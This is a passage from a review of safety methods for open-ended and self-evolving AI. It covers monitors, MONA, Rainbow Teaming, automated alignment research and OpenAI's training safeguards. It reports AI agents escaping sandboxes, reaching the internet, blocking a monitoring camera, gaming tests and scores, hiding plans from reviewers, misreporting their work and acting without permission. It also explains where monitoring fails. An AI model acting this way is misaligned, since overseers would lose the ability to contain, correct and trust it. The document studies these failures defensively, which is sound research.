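Restricting the kinds of variety that a search looks for can also save time. Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023), in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, evolved virtual creatures together with the terrains they crossed. One version sorted the terrains by hand-made features with fixed limits. Another used novelty as a dimension of the map, so the map could keep changing as the search found new terrains. Both versions solved a diverse range of environments, but the one with fixed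 limits explored a large set more quickly. It could not grow beyond those limits, so the trade-off was between speed and long-term novelty rather than between speed and safety.

None of these experiments measured safety. Their constraints mostly excluded candidates that were useless for the task, and removing those does little harm to the search. But dangerous candidates may be useful for the task. The fastest way for a robot to walk might damage its motors, and a rule against walking that way would protect the robot but slow it down.

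### Staying close to safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues propose restricting exploration to the neighbourhood of behaviours that people already know to be safe. This borrows from safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where some methods assume that similar behaviours have similar effects. If h(x) is the harm from a tested behaviour x, d(x, y) is the distance from x to an untested behaviour y, and L is the most that harm can change per unit of distance, then

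h(y) ≤ h(x) + L · d(x, y).

Suppose the highest acceptable harm is 10, a tested behaviour has a harm of 6, and L is 2. Every behaviour within two units of the tested one is then acceptable. If the search tests a behaviour at that distance and measures a harm of 7, it can safely go another 1.5 units. The safe region grows as the search tests more behaviours, so the search isn't confined to its starting point.

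The search cannot cross a harmful region, though, even if excellent and harmless behaviours lie on the other side. The method also depends on knowing L. This is realistic for the speed of a motor, but not for a program that rewrites itself, because a small change to its code can have a very large effect. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 made its score meaningless by removing a few markers from its code.

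The same problem affects another proposal by Sheth and colleagues, a budget that limits how complex each artifact can be or how much it can differ from the previous one. The budget would give people more time to understand each change, but it would not guarantee that small changes have small consequences. Sheth and colleagues do not report tests of either proposal.

### Does evolution repeat itself?

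To steer a search, a designer has to predict what a change in the rules will do. Biological evolution is the main source of evidence on whether this is possible. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if someone could replay the tape of life, nothing like humans would evolve again. Simon Conway Morris took the opposite view. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* explains that he thought evolution repeats itself because the world offers a limited number of niches, each with a limited number of engineering solutions.

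Biologists can now replay evolution on a small scale. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, mostly microbes. The best-known study began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, grown on limited glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 have larger cells, grow faster and are much fitter than their ancestor. The populations gained beneficial mutations in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same point in the DNA.

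Predictability depends on what is being predicted. Fitness is usually the most repeatable, physical traits less so, and individual mutations the least. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, similarly argues that some predictability can emerge at higher levels even though single mutations are unpredictable.

The more worrying result for a designer is that the 12 populations have similar fitness on glucose but vary considerably on other nutrients. Blount and colleagues report that this is common in other experiments. If AI agents from several runs all score 90% on the training tasks, the designer cannot assume that they will behave alike in new conditions.

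Rare innovations are even harder to predict. The medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and it grew several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved it after more than 65,000 generations. If a new ability has a one in 12 chance of appearing in each run, a designer who watches five runs has a 65% chance of never seeing it.

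Blount and colleagues wanted to know whether this population had been lucky with a single mutation. They had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in total. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change must have made the ability possible, more than 10,000 generations before it first appeared.

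In another lineage of the same experiment, bacteria with lower fitness eventually replaced fitter relatives. Replays showed that they prevailed because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later. A rule that kept only the fittest bacteria would have eliminated them. Similarly, a safety check based on an agent's current behaviour could overlook its potential to change.

### When history matters less

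A strong change in the environment can override some of this history. In one experiment that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers took a bacterium from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They started three new populations from each and fed them maltose instead. The new populations' fitness differed greatly at first but was much more similar after 1,000 generations.

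*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) reports a comparable pattern in self-copying programs. Wagenaar and Adami let copies of populations adapt to one environment and then moved them to another. Adaptation mattered most, and history less, when the two environments were very different, while programs moved to a similar environment adapted more slowly and were more strongly influenced by their history. Researchers later gave digital organisms histories of different lengths and also found that adaptation overwhelmed even a long history if the new environment favoured different traits, but that a long history mattered as much as adaptation if the environments overlapped.

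This suggests that a slight correction to the incentives may have less predictable results than a drastic one, because the results depend more on how the agents have already developed. But after a drastic change, Wagenaar and Adami's programs quickly lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment did not reward. Agents could lose a safe habit in the same way if the new incentives did not reward it.

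Digital organisms can also have hidden turning points like the one before citrate use. In a dissertation on digital evolution, Ferguson (2024) reports that single mutations could change the evolution of learning from a rare possibility to a near certainty, and that such mutations occurred in every lineage studied. This gives designers some hope of predicting an innovation once they find its turning point, but a tiny, apparently harmless change can also determine what happens much later.

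### Foxes and cane toads

Animal breeding shows that people can steer the products of evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders turned wolves into dogs, and that foxes became tame within 30 generations of selection. The foxes came from fur farms, where people may already have favoured calmer animals, but 30 generations is still very short by evolutionary standards.

Other interventions went badly wrong. In 1935, people released cane toads in Australia to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread widely and poisoned native predators that ate them. So-called killer bees came from an attempt to breed bees that would make more honey.

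The fox breeders could observe the trait they wanted in every animal, choose the parents in each generation and keep the foxes in cages. The people who released the toads had none of this control. They could not favour toads that ate beetles, and the outcome depended on prey and predators that nobody managed. Selective breeding alone is not enough, since the bee breeders lost control once their bees escaped.

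Ecoffet and colleagues see the foxes and dogs as evidence that an agent produced by an open-ended process can still be deliberately shaped afterwards. A designer could let a search run freely in a closed simulation and then train the resulting agents to be safe, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs. However, a breeder can see the desired trait directly when a fox approaches a person calmly, whereas an artificial agent that behaves well during a test may have learned only to pass the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Changing the rules of a world full of interacting agents is more like releasing toads than breeding foxes, because the result depends on how all the other agents respond.

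### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much chance affects an open-ended search. A researcher runs the search for a fixed time, copies its complete state, and continues the copies with different random numbers. The copies share a history, so any later differences come from chance after the copying. Blount and colleagues did something similar when they revived frozen bacteria.

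Suppose a researcher forks a search into 20 copies at each of three points, after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps, and counts how many copies later produce agents that cheat. If the counts are 1, 2 and 15, something between steps 2,000 and 3,000 made cheating likely. The researcher can then fork the run at more points in that interval to find the change responsible. If the counts were 10 at every point, the tendency would have been present from the start or come from the incentives, rather than from a chance event during the run.

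The experiment is less informative about rare events. If none of 20 copies cheats, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 copies. If each copy cost as much as a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, 20 would cost $440,000 and 300 would cost $6.6 million.

Copying the state can also be difficult. A program can save every agent and course in a simulation such as POET, which runs on one set of computers, but an agent that uses websites or talks to people depends on responses that nobody can save. Sheth and colleagues note that open-ended runs are hard to reproduce because this feedback and the agents' internal states are difficult to recreate, and that small differences can grow quickly.

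Before Ecoffet and colleagues made their proposal in 2020, digital evolution researchers had studied chance and history, but not with newer open-ended algorithms or with safety in mind. A test for safety would have to compare more than the copies' scores, because copies with the same score could still behave differently in a new environment, as the bacteria did.

### Human selection

Designers who cannot predict where a search will go can try to correct its course as it runs. In interactive evolution, a person picks which candidates reproduce. In 2014, Woolley and Stanley combined this with novelty search. The person chose promising candidates, and the program could then search for new behaviours starting from them. The person gave the search a direction, which novelty search lacks, and the program produced more variety than a person could by choosing from one small set after another.

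Ecoffet and colleagues report that human input made the search more efficient in these early experiments. They suggest that it might also make the results safer, but the experiments did not test this. A person who selects by appearance might recognise a robot that moves dangerously but miss a flaw in its code.

Human selection is also slow. Sheth and colleagues mention that FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing objects into bins. If a person spent ten seconds judging each iteration, the work would take nearly 350 eight-hour days. Researchers therefore have to decide which choices most need a person. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences on a limited number of choices and using it to guide the rest of the search.

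### Models of what people find interesting

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model for a similar purpose. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune developed it to choose tasks for a learning agent. An earlier approach favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, because these are neither too easy nor too hard. But an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as collecting five pieces of wood, then six, then seven.

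OMNI combines this measure of progress with the language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. The model receives a list of the tasks that the agent already performs well and selects others that would be interestingly different. After the agent has learned to collect wood, for example, the model might select building a table rather than collecting more wood. In experiments that included a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, agents trained with OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

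The method can make a search more creative by keeping it away from pointless variety, which is another case of guidance helping discovery. But interesting tasks can be unsafe, such as finding a new way to break into a computer. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of interestingness may not match human values and could produce artifacts that are new but misleading.

The model's judgement also becomes part of the explicit incentives. If a search creates its own tasks and uses this judgement to select them, it may find tasks that sound interesting but lead to nothing useful. A model that learned from existing text might reject an important idea because it resembles nothing people have valued before. Either mistake would reduce creativity without making the search safer.

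### Learned incentives

A more ambitious proposal by Ecoffet and colleagues would train a controller to write the incentives. The researcher gives the controller an exact objective, the controller chooses a reward or selection rule, and the open-ended search runs with that rule. The researcher then scores the resulting agents by the original objective and adjusts the controller. If φ stands for the controller's parameters, J for an objective, C_φ(J) for the incentives that the controller chooses, and S for the search that turns incentives into agents, the best controller is

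φ* = argmax_φ E[J(S(C_φ(J)))].

The expected value averages over objectives and the randomness of the search. This resembles the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, but their method found one reward for one measure of fitness. The controller has to work for many objectives, ideally including some absent from its training.

For example, one objective might be to produce agents that store food, and another to produce agents that share it. The controller could learn that long winters encourage storage, while food that one agent cannot gather alone encourages sharing. Because each objective is exact, a failure would mean that the controller could not steer the search, rather than that the aim was badly specified. The experiment would therefore test control separately from the problem of describing what people want.

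Ecoffet and colleagues cite Evolved Policy Gradients (Houthooft and colleagues, 2018) as early work in this direction. The method evolves the formula a reinforcement learning agent uses to adjust its policy, and keeps the formulas that lead to high reward. But the agents it trains are not open-ended, so its success is little evidence of whether a controller could steer a search that keeps producing new behaviours.

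Cost would be a serious obstacle, because the researcher must run a search with each set of incentives before scoring it. If each trial cost as much as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs, 1,000 trials would cost $22 million. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend cheap, low-stakes systems for such experiments. They also acknowledge that the method would not help a designer whose objective leaves something out. A more capable controller might then produce agents that exploit the omission more effectively.

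### Limiting long-term strategies

MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives up some unexpected strategies on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise at step t is

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

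where r is the reward and γ determines how much later rewards count. Under MONA, the agent learns from

r_t + a_t.

Here a_t is the overseer's approval of the action, which reflects how useful the overseer thinks the action will be. The agent gets no credit for later rewards that the overseer did not foresee.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes. Suppose also that the second step earns an average reward of 1.0 after weak tests and 0.6 after thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours weak tests. Under MONA, the first step earns only the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and weak ones 0.2, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though they make the second step harder.

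Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a similar coding task. A model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but a model trained with MONA did not. In another experiment, a simulated agent could earn more reward by first blocking a camera that monitored it, and MONA prevented this too. MONA does not prevent hacks that pay off within a single step, and an agent may also learn to win approval with actions that only look useful.

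Singh and colleagues' agents, which learned to open empty boxes before any food appeared, illustrate how steering can limit creativity. An overseer who did not know that food was coming would probably have withheld approval, and the agents would not have been ready when it arrived.

The protection MONA provides might also fail inside an open-ended search. Krueger and colleagues found that short-sighted learners gave up immediate reward for later reward when an outer process selected among them. If an archive favours agents with high total scores, it could bring back the multi-step strategies that MONA removed from training. Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA in such a system. A designer who combined the two would have to use the overseer's approval to select agents as well as to train them.

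### Finding good results without trying bad ones

Most of these methods influence what a search produces, but some candidates are too dangerous to test even once. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding desirable candidates without evaluating catastrophic ones. A small map like those in MAP-Elites shows when this is possible.

Suppose the map has 10 rows and 10 columns, and a mutation moves a candidate one square up, down or sideways. One square near the middle is forbidden. Candidates can enter it only from the four squares next to it, so the designer bars candidates in those four squares from reproducing. The search can still fill those four from their other neighbours, so it reaches the other 99 squares but never the forbidden one.

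This costs nothing unless the search can reach a square it wants only through the barred ones. If the forbidden square lies diagonally next to a corner, for example, both squares that lead to the corner are barred, and the search loses the corner. Several forbidden squares can do much more damage:

| Forbidden squares | Other squares that the search cannot reach |
|---|---|
| One near the middle | None |
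| One diagonally next to a corner | The corner |
| All of row 5 except one square near the middle | The 40 squares in rows 1 to 4 |
| All of row 5 except three adjacent squares near the middle | None |

In each case, the search starts in the lower half of the map, away from the barred squares. If the gap in row 5 is one square wide, the designer has to bar that square because it has a forbidden neighbour on either side. If the designer allowed reproduction there, a mutation would have a 50% chance of entering a forbidden square, a 25% chance of crossing to the other side and a 25% chance of going back. The search would have only a one in three chance of crossing before it evaluated a forbidden candidate. If the gap is three squares wide, the search can cross through the middle square without risk. The conflict between creativity and safety therefore depends on where the dangers are as well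 as how many there are.

Real mutations break the guarantee because they change the genome, while the map describes behaviour. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) points out that the best candidates in different squares often have similar genomes although they behave differently. A small genetic change can therefore move a candidate to a distant square. MAP-Elites also evaluates each new candidate before assigning it to a square, so a robot that belongs in the "damages itself" square has already damaged itself before the program places it there. The algorithm's random starting designs carry the same risk. If one square is forbidden and 20 starting designs each land on a random square, there is an 18% chance that at least one lands on the forbidden square.

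Barring reproduction from squares near the forbidden one does not stop mutations from jumping to it from farther away. Even if only 1% of mutations send a candidate to a random square instead of a neighbouring one, a search with 10,000 mutations has a 63% chance of landing on the forbidden square.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a less strict benchmark based on the innovation engine, a version of MAP-Elites that evolves images to match many categories. The search must find high-scoring images for a list of wanted categories without finding any for a list of forbidden ones. The designer controls only which images are more likely to reproduce. The search might use relationships between categories, for instance by avoiding images of tools that resemble weapons. Weak matches to a forbidden category would not count as failures, so the search could use them as warnings.

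Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler test in which novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without evaluating any that make the robot hit a wall. They ran neither test, and neither seems to have become a standard benchmark, so it is unclear how much discovery a search would have to give up to avoid a realistic set of dangers.

Experience alone would be a slow way to establish safety from serious dangers. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 evaluations, the average risk per evaluation has to be about one in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million evaluations without an accident. A simulation can run them without hurting anyone, but they are evidence of real-world safety only if the simulated dangers match the real ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest checking this with two simulations, a rough one for the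 search and a more accurate one that stands in for reality. With POET, for example, researchers could change some of the physical constants after training and see which robots still cross their courses.

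## Can human and automated oversight keep up with a system that keeps changing?

A test before release covers only the artifacts that exist at the time and the situations the testers thought of. Even a model that stays the same can fail when people start using it for new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards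 with these failures in mind, so the replay provides little evidence about how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

A good test result for one version of a system does not guarantee a good result for the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on a model the company decided not to release. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor because it was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI found this by testing again before release, but a self-evolving agent can produce new versions without a release to prompt another test.

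Established risk management methods also assume a more stable system. They start by defining what a product is for and where people will use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. An open-ended system can outgrow any list of intended uses, so Sheth and colleagues propose overseeing it for as long as it runs.

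### Layered review

In layered review, lightweight monitors screen every artifact and pass doubtful cases to more capable or resource-intensive reviewers. People look only at the cases that remain. Sheth and colleagues propose this for open-ended systems but do not test it.

OpenAI has built a similar system for its own models and expanded it after the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how it works. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a language model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes. If the responsible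 teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A September incident is better evidence, because OpenAI did not know about it when building the system. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, but only after the model had got out, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

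These models were not fully open-ended, though they did change during training. A more novel system would especially strain the lowest layer, because a case that it misses never reaches the others. If three layers each catch 90% of the harmful cases that reach them, only 73% of harmful cases will be caught by all three. Adding a layer on top can reduce false alarms but cannot recover cases the lowest layer missed. The lowest layer therefore has to flag doubtful cases too, which creates more work for the reviewers above it.

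### A review budget

Suppose a search produces 2,000 artifacts per day. The automated layers flag 2% of the familiar ones, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each flagged one. They also flag every artifact of a new kind, and each of those takes 60 minutes to review. Three reviewers each work seven hours per day, or 1,260 minutes in total.

Let N be the number of artifacts per day, v the share that are of a new kind, f the share of familiar artifacts that are flagged, m and k the minutes for a familiar and a new case, and C the reviewers' minutes per day. The reviewers keep up as long as

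N[(1 − v)fm + vk] ≤ C, or v ≤ (C/N − fm)/(k − fm).

With these numbers, v can be at most (0.63 − 0.3)/(60 − 0.3), or 0.55%. The reviewers can handle 11 new kinds of artifact per day but fall behind at 12.

| Change to the example | New kinds that reviewers can handle per day |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| A fourth reviewer | 18 |
| Only 1% of familiar artifacts flagged | 16 |
| New kinds take 30 minutes instead of 60 | 22 |
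| 4,000 artifacts per day instead of 2,000 | 1 |

Doubling the output harms oversight the most because reviewing routine cases then takes almost the whole day. If the search keeps producing 2,000 artifacts but 20 are of new kinds, the backlog grows by almost nine hours of work every day.

OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts stops the work if reviewers cannot clear an alert in time, which prevents this kind of backlog from turning into unreviewed activity. In the example, such a rule would slow the search to about 1,400 artifacts per day when 1% are of a new kind, so review capacity would limit the speed of discovery.

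The reviewers' time goes further if the automated layers learn from each verdict, since a new kind of artifact then needs a long review only once. But reviewers can still fall behind if new artifacts become harder to understand. If eight new kinds appear per day and the time needed to review each grows by 1% daily, the reviewers keep up at first but fall behind after 33 days.

### Overseers that develop alongside the system

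A monitor trained on earlier artifacts may not recognise later ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve with the main system, perhaps through their own open-ended search. Such an overseer would learn to judge new classes of artifact and adjust how much uncertainty it tolerates. Other systems might simulate where the main system's search is heading, so people can intervene before a harmful artifact appears.

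One way to build such an overseer would be a loop:

1. The overseer predicts which of the main system's artifacts are harmful.
2. A separate search looks for artifacts that the overseer is likely to misjudge.
3. People label a sample of these difficult cases.
4. The overseer retrains on the new labels and on an archive of earlier failures, so that it does not forget old dangers while learning about new ones.

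The human labels matter because two systems that learn only from each other cannot gain information about human standards. Part of the archive should also stay out of training so that people can check whether the overseer is getting worse.

Competition led the hide-and-seek agents to develop new strategies, and it might do the same for an overseer and its opponent. But once the overseer's verdict affects which artifacts survive, the main search favours those that the overseer wrongly approves, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. Researchers can reduce this pressure by not using the verdict as a reward, but they cannot remove it entirely, because discarding flagged artifacts is also selection.

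Sheth and colleagues report no trial of a co-evolving overseer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related practice, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its training environment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The attacks improve as the models do. These attacks test whether the environment can contain a model, which is easier to score than whether an overseer can recognise a new kind of harm.

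### Limits on complexity

Another of Sheth and colleagues' untested proposals is a complexity budget, which would keep review times from growing without limit. The designer might limit each program to 1,000 lines, or let each version change at most 20 lines of its parent. The system would reject anything larger before it entered the archive.

A fixed limit on the size of artifacts eventually ends open-endedness. If a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 possible designs, and a search that tries 1,000 new ones per day runs out in less than three years. With larger artifacts, the number of designs is practically inexhaustible but still finite. Raising the limit as reviewers learn would avoid this problem. Limiting the change per step instead would also avoid it, though many small steps can still add up to something nobody understands.

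Size is also a poor measure of how hard an artifact is to judge. A short program can download a long one, and a search with a line limit may come to favour dense code that takes longer to read. To protect reviewers' time, the designer would have to measure how long reviews take and adjust the limit to match.

### Explaining designs that no human made

An open-ended search might produce new network architectures as well as new behaviours. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the usual ways of interpreting a network often need manual analysis and suit only particular architectures. One such method looks for the inputs that activate a given neuron, so it works only on networks that have something like neurons. Brains evolved without any documentation of their design, and neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how they work. A search that kept producing architectures of even moderate complexity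 could create a similar problem with each new design.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want to automate interpretation. They admit that the task is hard to define precisely enough for machine learning, since there is no agreed way to score explanations. One option is to score them by how well they predict an agent's behaviour in new situations. But if every door so far had been red, "it seeks doors" and "it seeks red things" would score equally well until a test included a blue door.

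As a more immediate step, they suggest applying existing methods to agents from current open-ended searches to see where the methods fail. For now, many self-evolving agents are easier to inspect than this problem suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hack, for example, was visible in ordinary code. OpenAI's classifiers read a model's internal activity, but people designed the architecture of those models. If a search redesigned the network, each new design would probably need new classifiers.

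### A second simulator

Checking simulated robots in the real world is expensive. Ecoffet and colleagues list what a robotics researcher would need, including a physical robot, an accurate simulation of it, a physical copy of its surroundings, and a way to score the results. Open-ended search adds to the cost because it may involve many interacting robots or environments that also evolve. For POET, someone would have to build each obstacle course by hand.

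This is why they suggest using a second, more accurate simulator in place of the real world. Researchers could rebuild POET's courses in a more realistic physics engine instead of only changing POET's physical constants. They could also let the agents adapt to the second simulator and measure how much further training the agents need.

This test could expose behaviour that depends on a flaw in the first simulator. For example, the hide-and-seek agents could not have ridden on boxes in a simulator that let them push themselves along only while standing on the ground. The test can also measure how reliable a safety check is. If eight of 100 robots that pass a check in the first simulator damage themselves in the second, the check misses a substantial number of dangerous robots.

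Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it, and they acknowledge that a second simulator does not fully represent reality. Both simulators may contain the same mistake. The second also stops being an independent test if researchers keep adjusting the search until the agents it produces pass.

### Searching for failures

Open-ended search can also help find the problems that oversight must address. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to collect prompts that get harmful answers from a language model. Each cell of the map combines a category of risk, such as fraud, with a style of attack, such as role play. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one from the cell's current prompt. The more effective prompt stays in the cell.

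The method found hundreds of effective prompts, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model tested. Training models on these prompts made them safer without reducing their general performance. RainbowPlus, a successor from 2025, stores many prompts in each cell instead of one, so that a strong attack does not displace equally useful alternatives.

A broad collection of attacks is more useful to developers than many versions of one attack, because it shows them several weaknesses. But people choose the categories in advance, so the search finds new examples of known dangers more readily than new kinds of danger. The judge model can also be wrong, and then the collection fills with prompts that only appear to work.

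Rainbow Teaming attacks a fixed model. Sheth and colleagues suggest using similar methods to attack an entire open-ended process, with adversarial environments as well as prompts. The attacks would have to continue throughout the run, since a record of an agent's weaknesses may be out of date once the agent has changed itself.

### Automated alignment researchers

Repairing a failure after it is found still depends on scarce human researchers. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

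For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It read a survey of the literature and the results of the other agents, which they shared on a forum and a leaderboard.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
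4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and posted it for the other agents to see.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that raises three benchmarks from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 closes 50%, 50% and 25% of the gaps and scores about 40%. If the third benchmark stays at 0.8, the overall score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. The program also rejected any method that clearly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

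For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit that holds multi-turn conversations with the model. The variety of benchmarks mattered because improving only one did not produce results that generalised.

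Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In a separate test, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

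The system has an archive but is not very open-ended. It optimises a fixed score, and its ideas became slightly less varied over time. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge rated sufficiently novel, the winning methods became more original. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

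The methods also became more complex during each run. More complex methods tended to score better, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. This suggests that a complexity limit might have lowered scores only slightly in this setting, although Chen and colleagues did not test one.

After the runs, another monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor used the same model as the agents, so the two may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying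 hard to avoid detection.

In an early trial closer to current practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because this trial optimised the Petri score, Petri was not the independent test it had been in the main experiments.

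Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the main gap for a system that keeps changing. The experiments on misevolution suggest they might not. Developers could repeat the repair after each change, but only for failures that already have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only after days of work. Each experiment would then take longer, and alignment would progress more slowly than capability.

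Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that without a reliable benchmark, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align.

### Requirements for training runs

Most of these methods can also operate before release, and recent incidents have led OpenAI to set conditions for training runs themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines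 as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the initial guidelines. They cover reinforcement learning only and leave out deployment. Among other things, developers should:

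- review training tasks for flaws and penalise models that exploit them;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress;
- attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run;
- store agents' records so that nobody can alter them;
- monitor runs live and pause them automatically when a serious alert occurs.

The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that could see it might reward reasoning that looks harmless, and the model could learn to hide its plans.

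OpenAI says that by November it had begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, and had begun training frontier models without live internet access. It had already introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model, according to an OpenAI policy post. Within 35 seconds of a command, the company can also stop research models from producing further output, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. This control is part of the system that runs the models, so individual projects don't need their own off switches. The September internet breach led to an 11-day halt in training and evaluating the most capable models, according to the same report.

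These requirements have had real costs, but the company set them and largely judges its own compliance. Thezvi considers the September guidelines a major improvement if OpenAI fully implements them, but is unsure they would be enough. Open-ended systems add a difficulty because a safety case applies to a given context. If an agent can acquire tools or rewrite its memory, its safety case would have to state which changes invalidate it and require a new review.

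### The dispute over deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that this work has to come before open-ended agents are deployed. They want regulators to require audits of sufficiently capable systems and companies to test their oversight rigorously. They accept weaker guarantees for art or games than for medicine or robotics. It is less clear how much delay they want, because they say the risks need attention before further development but also that they do not want to restrict open-ended research broadly.

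Hughes and colleagues emphasise what people would lose without open-endedness. In their view, superhuman AI has to be open-ended because it must keep making discoveries that are new to people but that people can still learn from. They also take the risks seriously, but expect developers can manage them by building on known safety methods. OpenAI's monitoring and the automated alignment researchers offer some support for this, as both adapt familiar tools. Neither has yet been applied to a system that keeps inventing new kinds of artifact.

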